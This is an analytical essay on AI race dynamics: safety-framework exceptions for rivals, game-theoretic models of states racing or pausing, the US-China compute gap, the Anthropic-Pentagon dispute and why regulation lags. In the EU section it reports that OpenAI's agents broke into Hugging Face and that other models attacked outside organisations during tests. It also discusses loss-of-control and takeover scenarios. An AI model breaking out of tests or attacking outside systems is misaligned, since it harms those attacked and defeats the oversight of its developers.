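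Spending on computing power creates a steadier pressure in the other direction. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5 per cent of American GDP in 2027. About 40 per cent of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios. The same chips can train a more capable model, serve customers or run safety experiments, so heavy spending isn't proof of recklessness. In Gan's model, companies that slow down use more of their compute to serve customers. But someone has to pay for the chips, and if customers will pay enough only for steadily better models, a company can afford a delay of weeks much more easily than one of years.

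### Promises with exceptions for rivals

Each leading company has published a safety framework, a policy on the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. The exceptions to these policies reflect competitive pressure.

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk had changed, say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

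Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was less specific. The company wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

Under the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

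The exceptions make some sense, because if a rival has already released a model that helps people make a biological weapon, restricting a similar model protects fewer people than before. But they also let the least careful company lower the standard for the others. If every developer adopted OpenAI's version and kept to it, none could relax its safeguards first, because each would have to wait for a less careful rival and then stay above that rival's level. A single developer with no such rule could start the decline.

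In February 2026 Anthropic went further. Except in the case described above, earlier versions of its policy had committed it to hold back a model until the required safeguards were ready, whatever its rivals did. The third major revision separated what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from "what we can achieve as an individual company", according to a company statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Anthropic promised more openness about its plans and its view of the risks. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, said the change showed that Anthropic thought it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities.

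Supporters of the revision answer that the old policy created bad incentives as models improved, and that no voluntary policy could have kept the risk low. Anthropic was also under pressure from the government at the time, not just from rivals. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was threatening to cancel a contract unless the company dropped some of its safeguards.

The revision is the best documentary evidence that competition weakens formal commitments, since Anthropic itself limited its commitments to what one company can achieve. Yet nine months later, under the weaker policy, it voluntarily delayed a model. Written promises are evidently a poor guide to a company's behavior, which can be more or less cautious than they suggest. They do give outsiders a standard to hold the company to, and the revision weakened that standard.

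### Can competition reward safety?

Amodei has long argued that competition between AI companies can encourage caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which a careful company's practices spread to the rest of the industry. The company publishes its safety methods so that others can adopt them. Its responsible practices also attract talented people, and rivals copy those practices to compete for the same recruits. Amodei says that when new employees chose Anthropic because of a good practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

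This is one executive's recollection, and it includes no figures or named practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but thinks it can mislead rivals. A candidate may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, and the rival that hears about it will overestimate how much recruits care about that practice.

The embedded evaluators are better evidence. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside specialists work inside the company with nearly an employee's access. Altman called it a "great idea" and promised almost at once that OpenAI, a rival, would do the same, though no law required it. The White House accord later that month recommended similar steps across the industry. By the end of November, people from METR, SecureBio and Accenture were working inside Anthropic.

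But a company can admit evaluators without slowing its training, which would be a much bigger sacrifice. The race to the top may therefore work well for precautions that require little sacrifice and impress recruits, but much less well for getting companies to give up a lead. Amodei accepts that there is a tension, because a company influences its rivals most when it is at the front, and being there speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the influence isn't worth the acceleration. In his view, Anthropic's example draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and even the most responsible company is nowhere near careful enough.

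Customers could reward safety too. Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the Department of Homeland Security, compares AI with airlines, which define success as arriving on time without a crash. But airlines can't hide crashes, and they answer to regulators who investigate them. An AI company's customers mostly see whether the product works for them, and they see little of what its models do in internal tests, where the incidents of 2026 took place. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), OpenAI argues more broadly that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. That is a reason to want several AI companies, even if competition does not make any of them more careful.

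Reputation gives executives a more direct motive for caution. Altman said that more effort on safety would have a cost but would be worth it to keep people confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026)). The pauses after the summer's incidents fit this explanation, since the public had just learned what had gone wrong. The explanation applies less well to dangers that nobody outside the companies has seen.

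Liability also gives companies a reason to be careful. Amodei wants to keep the existing law, under which a company pays for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care, and he thinks complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from such claims. Neither he nor Mowshowitz believes liability is enough by itself. All of these rewards for caution are strongest when the failures to be avoided are common, visible and easy to trace to one company. The disasters that worry Coxon and Amodei would be rare, and outsiders might see no sign of one before it happened.

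### Does a slowdown serve the leading company?

Some critics think Amodei's motive is commercial. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that the September essay made a case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the charge more carefully. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it takes second place to the company's ambitions, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to put off the share sale. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and had made a profit for two quarters in a row. Karpf argues that every proposal in the essay would help Anthropic, which already carries out the tests it wants the government to require, and that the company could revise any proposal that got in its way.

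Rules differ in whether they help the leading company. Compulsory testing adds a cost that Anthropic already pays and that a small competitor might struggle to afford, so Karpf has a point about testing. But a limit on the speed of frontier development would constrain the leading company first and give the others time to catch up. Amodei has asked for both. The speed limit would be an odd request if his only aim were to protect a lead, unless he expected to lose it anyway.

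The support of Altman and Musk is only limited evidence that the plan was not designed to keep them in second place, because companies that are behind have their own reason to want the leader to slow down. Musk also rents data centres to Anthropic. Amodei's proposals in November, after Karpf's article, are stronger evidence about Anthropic's motives. He called for compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and said that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. A company that wanted to regulate itself would not normally ask for state regulation on top of federal regulation.

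Self-interest doesn't make a proposal wrong. The US Air Force stood to gain from the missile gap, but its forecasts were wrong because the missiles didn't exist. Anthropic's proposals should also be judged on the facts, and one of Karpf's objections holds up on that basis. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks have to admit supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators, and how they would stay independent when Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Many would end up applying to the company they were supposed to check. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before Enron collapsed. Until a law gives evaluators a right to be there, Anthropic can remove them whenever their findings would cost it too much money.

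## Does military competition make states race?

AI companies compete for customers and investors. Governments also fear that a rival with much better AI could defeat or coerce them. If that fear outweighs every other, no state will choose to stop, however dangerous the technology. Roussel and colleagues test this argument with a model in which two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause.

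### A race and a moratorium in the same model

One state, the frontrunner, leads the other, the laggard, by Δ in a combined measure of computing power, research and wealth. σ measures how hard it is to predict the winner. If both states race or both pause, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). If only one state races, Δ shifts by 0.15 in its favor.

Roussel and colleagues put a state's chance of losing control of its superintelligence at 15 per cent if it races and wins, and at zero if it pauses. They base the 15 per cent on surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

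A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does. *W* is the winner's advantage and corresponds to enmity in the Armstrong model. If the winner loses control, both states get −*C*. In the Armstrong model, a disaster is no worse than the worst possible defeat, which corresponds to a *C* of 0. Here *C* can be larger, depending on how bad a government thinks a disaster would be.

Suppose Δ and σ are both 0.1 and *W* is 1. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins 73 per cent of the time. If only the laggard races, its deficit of 0.1 becomes a lead of 0.05, and its chance of winning rises from 27 to 62 per cent. The table gives the payoffs when *C* is 1, which makes losing control as much worse than defeat as victory is better than defeat. The frontrunner's payoff comes first.

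| *C* = 1 | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontrunner pauses** | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.28, 0.44 |
| **Frontrunner races** | 0.65, −0.06 | 0.47, 0.08 |

The laggard does better by racing whether or not the frontrunner pauses. The frontrunner would pause if the laggard did, but it knows the laggard won't, so both race. Each ends up worse off than if both had paused.

If *C* is 6, the same two states pause.

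| *C* = 6 | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontrunner pauses** | 0.73, 0.27 | −0.18, −0.03 |
| **Frontrunner races** | −0.05, −0.76 | −0.28, −0.67 |

The frontrunner now does better by pausing than by racing, whatever the laggard does. The laggard can expect that pause and gets 0.27 by pausing too, compared with −0.03 by racing, so both have reason to pause even without a promise from the other.

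With these settings, a race is the only equilibrium when *C* is below 2.8, and a moratorium is the only one when *C* is above 4.3. Between those values, the states are in a stag hunt, where each will pause if it expects the other to pause.

A *C* of 4.3 is a demanding standard. A government might have to choose between certain defeat and a gamble that ends in either victory or loss of control. With a *C* of 1, it would gamble if the chance of victory were above 50 per cent. With a *C* of 4.3, the chance would have to be above 81 per cent. Leaders have differed widely on such choices. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the first atomic test destroying the atmosphere. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies that defeat is worse than disaster, which would make *C*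 negative.

The other inputs move the limits a good deal, as the paper's formulas show.

| Change to the example | Only a race below a *C* of | Only a moratorium above a *C* of |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| σ of 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| No lead | 1.6 | 8.9 |

With a longer lead, the frontrunner may pause even though the laggard races. This happens when Δ is 0.2 and *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The frontrunner still has a 62 per cent chance of winning, and would rather accept those odds than increase the danger by racing.

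The model may overstate the benefits of pausing. It assumes that two states that pause still get a superintelligence, that it is always safe, and that they lose nothing by waiting for it. Roussel and colleagues say σ partly reflects doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins. The model also treats each state as one decision-maker, although a president facing an election may discount a later disaster.

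In practice, governments act on the value of *C* they believe in. Roussel and colleagues think this value is rising, and cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and American policy has since moved the other way.

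### Can the reasons for racing be reasons to stop?

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman answer such proposals by accepting their premises. They assume that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent, and that governments know this and put survival first.

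On those premises, an American project would threaten China's survival. China would have a strong reason to stop it before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, in the hope of avoiding a wider war. China could also try to steal the American models, which would end the United States' lead if it succeeded and give China more reason to attack if it failed.

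Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might still avoid a conflict. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The American project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the electricity, chips and researchers it would need. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

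If advanced AI could give one state a decisive military advantage, loss of control would also be more likely. Gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene, so the advantage would have to come suddenly, leaving little time to test ways of controlling the system. A system able to defeat every army could also overpower the state that built it. Even if it stayed under control, the company, project leader or security officials in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country and could use it to stage a coup.

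Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the rival is more than one-ninth likely to hold back too. This threshold is much lower than the two-thirds in the earlier stag hunt table, but only because Katzke and Futerman chose such a large reward for mutual restraint.

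In their other, less reassuring example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. To change that decision, an agreement would have to bring the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent, and the United States would have to believe that it had.

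The argument is strongest against people who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage. Someone who expects AI to bring a large but gradual advantage can reject the first premise and still want to stay ahead. Katzke and Futerman accept this and say that the United States can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. The model by Roussel and colleagues suggests a further limit to the argument, because trust may not be enough to stop a race. With a *C* of 1, both states would be better off if both paused, but the laggard would race even if it were certain that the frontrunner would pause.

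### Defeat, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues identify three risks for a country that starts an AI race: it could lose the race, it could provoke a war, or everyone could lose control of the technology. They do not assume that superintelligence would be decisive.

A race could lead to war even without superintelligence, because it would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A nuclear state that was falling behind might let AI decide whether to launch its missiles. The Soviet "dead hand" system, which partly automated retaliation, is a precedent. Governments might also fear that a rival's AI could find their submarines and mobile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would keep these hidden even from a superintelligence. But a government that believed its missiles were vulnerable might still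 fire them early, even if it was wrong.

Rendall and colleagues consider a deliberate attack to stop a rival's AI programme less likely than Katzke and Futerman do. Leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over data centres that look harmless. That could change if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

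Disbelief in superintelligence makes a preventive attack less likely, but it also leads governments to underestimate the danger of losing control. In the two-state model, it would keep *C* low, and the states would keep racing.

Rendall and colleagues also see an opportunity in the third risk, because no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. Each country therefore has a reason to share with rivals the methods that prevent this. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

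### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead makes safety possible. He said a country that is well ahead can "cash in" part of its lead to spend time on alignment, and can then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. In the Armstrong model, the leader's safety rises with its lead, which supports the first part of this argument.

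Anthropic makes the political case in an essay about AI leadership in 2028. It warns that if China overtakes the United States, authoritarian governments will shape the rules for AI, and the best models will make large-scale automated repression possible. The company wants democracies to protect their advantage by not helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up.

The fear of repression is reasonable, but it affects *W*, how bad it would be to lose, not *C*. In the example above, *W* is already at its maximum, and the two states still pause when they fear loss of control enough. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could serve a dictator at home.

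They also have practical objections to Aschenbrenner's plan. It works only if China lets the United States finish first, and then either accepts American terms or can be disarmed with tolerable losses. It also requires an American government that would use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

Some safety precautions would reduce a country's lead more than others. Rules requiring companies to test models for dangerous abilities would hardly affect the American lead over China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that such testing might cost a company $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion it would cost to train GPT-6. However, the post also cites people at AI companies who said the larger burden would be complexity and staff.

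In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, published in November 2026, the analyst Dan Wang estimates the American lead at six to nine months. That is enough for several delays like Anthropic's six weeks, but less than the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain, and far less than the 51 extra months that Gan's companies take under a common rule. In a longer slowdown, the United States could use up its whole lead and still need China to slow down.

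### What the two governments say they want

The Trump administration describes its AI policy as a race. The title of its AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins "Winning the Race". In the plan, the administration promises to remove regulations that stand in the way and says it wants the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026, after the heads of the AI companies had called for a slower pace.

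But the plan sets no goal of building superintelligence. It says developers poorly understand how their most advanced models work, and recommends more research on controlling them. The government has also allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

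China's main AI policy promotes wide use. The "AI Plus" plan, published by its cabinet, the State Council, in August 2025, aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The following month, Chinese authorities issued a safety framework that lists loss of control among the dangers of AI. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China's uses of AI include scientific research, education and government services, and that its military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack.

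Some Chinese companies do have more ambitious goals. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, and the company intends to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. By comparison, Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Chan. Alibaba's plan doesn't establish that the Chinese government shares its goal, just as OpenAI's plans don't establish American policy.

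Official documents are weak evidence about secret programmes, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. A secret superintelligence project, however, would probably be harder to hide because it would need many chips and data centres.

### The compute gap

Satellites can photograph those buildings. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling units in satellite images and worked out how much heat the equipment could remove, and so how much power the computers could use. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were inside.

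Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site in China has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick. That is about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The 90 per cent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which should reach about 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028.

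One site could be unrepresentative, but broader figures also show China behind in compute. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At Cottier and Bye's conversion rate, these are equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, while Colossus 2 alone has the equivalent of about 1.1 million. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. Wang estimates a US-to-China compute ratio of about seven to one. The national gap is probably smaller because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips.

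The gap in AI models is smaller still. If compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, a sevenfold advantage would be worth about 17 months of growth, but Chinese models are only six to nine months behind. This fits Arbel and Tokson's argument that knowledge spreads quickly from whoever is ahead, and it means an advantage in chips does not bring an equal advantage in capability.

The United States could also close much of the gap by allowing chip exports to China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

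For now, the gap weakens the claim that China is about to overtake the United States. It also makes a large secret project harder, because the project would have to take scarce chips from companies that want them. Both points could stop holding if better algorithms eventually let developers build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

### Who tells the story of a race?

Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, examined the American account of China in the 2026 book chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors may believe the story, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat.

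In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim discuss the role of technology companies, which do much of the lobbying about China and can gain from it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, for example, wrote in August 2026 in favour of actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". In its essay on 2028, Anthropic likewise recommends holding back companies that compete with it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues warn that racing makes countries more secretive and less able to work together on safety.

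Chinese companies are serious competitors, and China's armed forces want AI. The evidence that the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world is much weaker. The case for an American race depends on that claim, because competition over exports or ordinary military equipment would not justify taking a large risk of losing control of AI.

The belief that military competition makes states race can affect policy even if it is wrong. Critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of falling behind. The American missile build-up of the 1960s began with a mistaken belief that the Soviet Union had more missiles.

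### When armed forces want what companies refuse

Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. Its employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In February 2025 the company removed both promises from its AI principles, though no law had forced it to. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two of its senior executives, explained the new principles by citing a global competition over AI, in which they thought democracies should lead.

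The government punished Anthropic after the company kept its limits on military use of its AI model, Claude. According to ASIS International's *Legal Report*, Anthropic had signed a contract with the Pentagon in 2024 and renewed it in 2025, on condition that the military did not use Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to add language allowing "any lawful use" to its AI contracts.

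Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth then met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. The company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later a Pentagon official ordered its removal within 180 days.

Anthropic sued, and the courts have disagreed with each other. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. She found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", Fortune (2026) reported. A second designation, made under a different law, was already before an appeals court, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) noted. On 25 September that court upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one, according to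 Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic then asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

The dispute is direct evidence that military demand can make caution cost a company business. A company considering similar limits now knows it might lose more than one contract. But the pressure has not been overwhelming. Amodei said in March that the designation left the vast majority of Anthropic's customers unaffected, and in November the company raised a record sum from investors. A weapons maker that depended on the Pentagon would have found it much harder to refuse.

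Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic is weaker evidence of a race to superintelligence. He wanted fewer limits on how the military used an existing model, and did not ask Anthropic to build a better one sooner. A government that expected its survival to depend on superintelligence would have had a strong reason to keep working with one of the best American developers, but the US government ordered its forces to stop using Anthropic's models.

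### Using AI and racing to superintelligence

Armed forces adopt AI to sort intelligence, plan supplies, defend networks and choose targets. The benefits come gradually and depend as much on training and organisation as on having the newest model. A country that falls a year behind can usually catch up. Katzke and Futerman start from the opposite assumption, that the first state to reach superintelligence gains an advantage so sudden that its rivals never recover.

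Military competition drives both countries to adopt AI. This is dangerous in itself because commanders may rely on systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions or leave people too little time to prevent a mistake. Military competition can also contribute indirectly to a race to superintelligence, since defence contracts help fund frontier AI companies and each new military use gives officials another reason to worry about a rival's progress.

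States can restrict military uses of AI without restricting the development of more capable models, and vice versa. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would leave companies free to train more capable models. A moratorium on superintelligence would let armies keep using their existing models, so a government could accept it without giving up most of the military benefits of AI.

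## Why do rules on AI arrive late?

Companies and governments that fear falling behind could hold back more easily if a law made their rivals hold back too. The laws on frontier AI in force in December 2026 mainly require developers to assess risks, publish safety policies and report serious incidents, and none of them limits how fast a company may improve its models.

### Too early to know, too late to change

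David Collingridge described the basic problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could steer it cheaply, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Legislators who act early can regulate the wrong thing. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. California nearly made a similar mistake with AI in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations and over $100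 million to train.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. That same month OpenAI released o1, which improved on earlier models through longer reasoning rather than a much bigger training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) conclude in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, a smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. The final training run for the base model behind DeepSeek's rival to o1 apparently cost less than $6 million.

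This is a stronger argument against the bill's threshold than against acting early. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies based on how much they spend on AI research. Such a rule would have covered o1-mini and everything else OpenAI built.

Waiting has also raised the financial cost of strict rules. Much of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, so a law that sharply slowed development would hurt millions of savers.

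With AI, the time between clear evidence of a danger and the point when it is too late to prevent it may be short. Winter and Bullock point out that developers do not always know what a new model can do, and that institutions tend to underestimate exponential growth. For over a decade the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by roughly 25 per cent a year. If a danger became clear one year before it was too late to prevent, and a law took three years, legislators would have to start two years before they had the evidence.

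### Europe's timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal focused on particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. During the negotiations, legislators added rules for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier companies build.

| Date | Step | Years since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
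| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3.3 |
| February 2025 | Bans on especially harmful uses apply | 3.8 |
| August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models apply | 4.3 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 5.3 |
| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply (originally August 2026) | 6.6 |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside products apply (originally August 2027) | 7.3 |

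High-risk AI systems are those whose mistakes could seriously harm people's safety or rights, such as systems used in hiring or medical devices. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for these systems through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties would have applied. The amending law took eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 months for the original Act.

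The postponement did not change the duties on general-purpose models, but developers had to obey them for a year before the European Commission could enforce them. The Commission used that year for technical discussions with the companies. Since August it has been able to demand documents, test models and order changes. It can also fine a company €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

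OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face just before the EU's new powers to enforce the AI Act took effect. Tech Policy Press reported in *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* that a European association of small technology companies called this "an uncomfortable coincidence". OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also attacked outside organisations during tests, voluntarily gave the EU's AI Office some documents. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

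On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). On that timetable, a case would open about five months after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

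The Commission may also lack the authority to act. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Some lawyers think the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents, although Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers are right, a company could use a dangerous model internally to help build the next one before the Act's duties applied to either.

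Staffing is another constraint on the EU AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate. The report recommended that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### American states and the federal government

Congress has passed no general law on the safety of frontier AI, so the states have acted first.

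| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | A California senator introduces SB 1047 |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes it |
| January 2025 | The same senator introduces SB 53 |
| March 2025 | New York legislators introduce the RAISE Act |
| July 2025 | The US Senate rejects a ban on enforcing state AI laws, 99 to 1 |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | President Trump orders a legal campaign against state AI laws; New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
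| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 |
| January 2027 | The RAISE Act and SB 315 take effect |
| 2028 | Illinois begins to require annual independent audits |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects some employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (The Paypers, November 2026). SB 315 is the first state law to require outside audits of these companies (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

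SB 53 took one year from introduction to taking effect, and the RAISE Act will have taken 1.8 years. SB 315 takes effect about half a year after the governor signed it. But SB 53 was California's second attempt, and the state needed 1.9 years to get its first rule, counting from SB 1047. By comparison, a takeoff at full speed in Gan's model would finish in 18 months.

The ranking changes if the delay is measured from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when most legislators first noticed these models. The EU's duties on general-purpose models applied 2.7 years later, California's after 3.1 years, and those of New York and Illinois will apply after 4.1. The EU's slow procedure produced duties five months before California's quick one because the EU had already started when ChatGPT was released. However, California could enforce its rules seven months before the EU, which had a one-year grace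 period.

The federal government, by contrast, dropped a proposed reporting rule after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on. The Commerce Department had proposed the rule under President Biden. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months to comply.

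In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI. A later version shortened the ban to five years and applied it only to states that took certain federal broadband money. Winter and Bullock find no precedent for Congress overriding nearly all state laws on a technology before passing any federal law on it. They also doubt that Congress would soon have replaced the state laws with federal ones, since only 27 of its bills became law in 2023.

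After the Senate rejected a proposal to block state AI laws, President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect three weeks later.

### Did competition cause the delay?

Opponents of early rules argue that a country that regulates AI will lose to one that does not, and that its rules will not make the world safer. In his December 2025 order, Trump said that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win a race with adversaries. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without European-style rules.

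The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement of the high-risk duties to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Council of the EU's statement *Artificial Intelligence* (29 June 2026) also calls the change a step towards "a more competitive European Union". The statement does not mention China, but it cites a report by Mario Draghi, who had urged the EU to close its innovation gap with the United States and China. Competitiveness was therefore part of the official case for delay, but mainly as a concern about the administrative burden of compliance.

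In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller ones became just as dangerous. He also worried about holding back innovation. He did not base his objections on China either.

Officials do not always give their real reasons, and companies had been lobbying them. OpenAI warned in August 2024 that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. A year later, investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, backed a new campaign group, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act.

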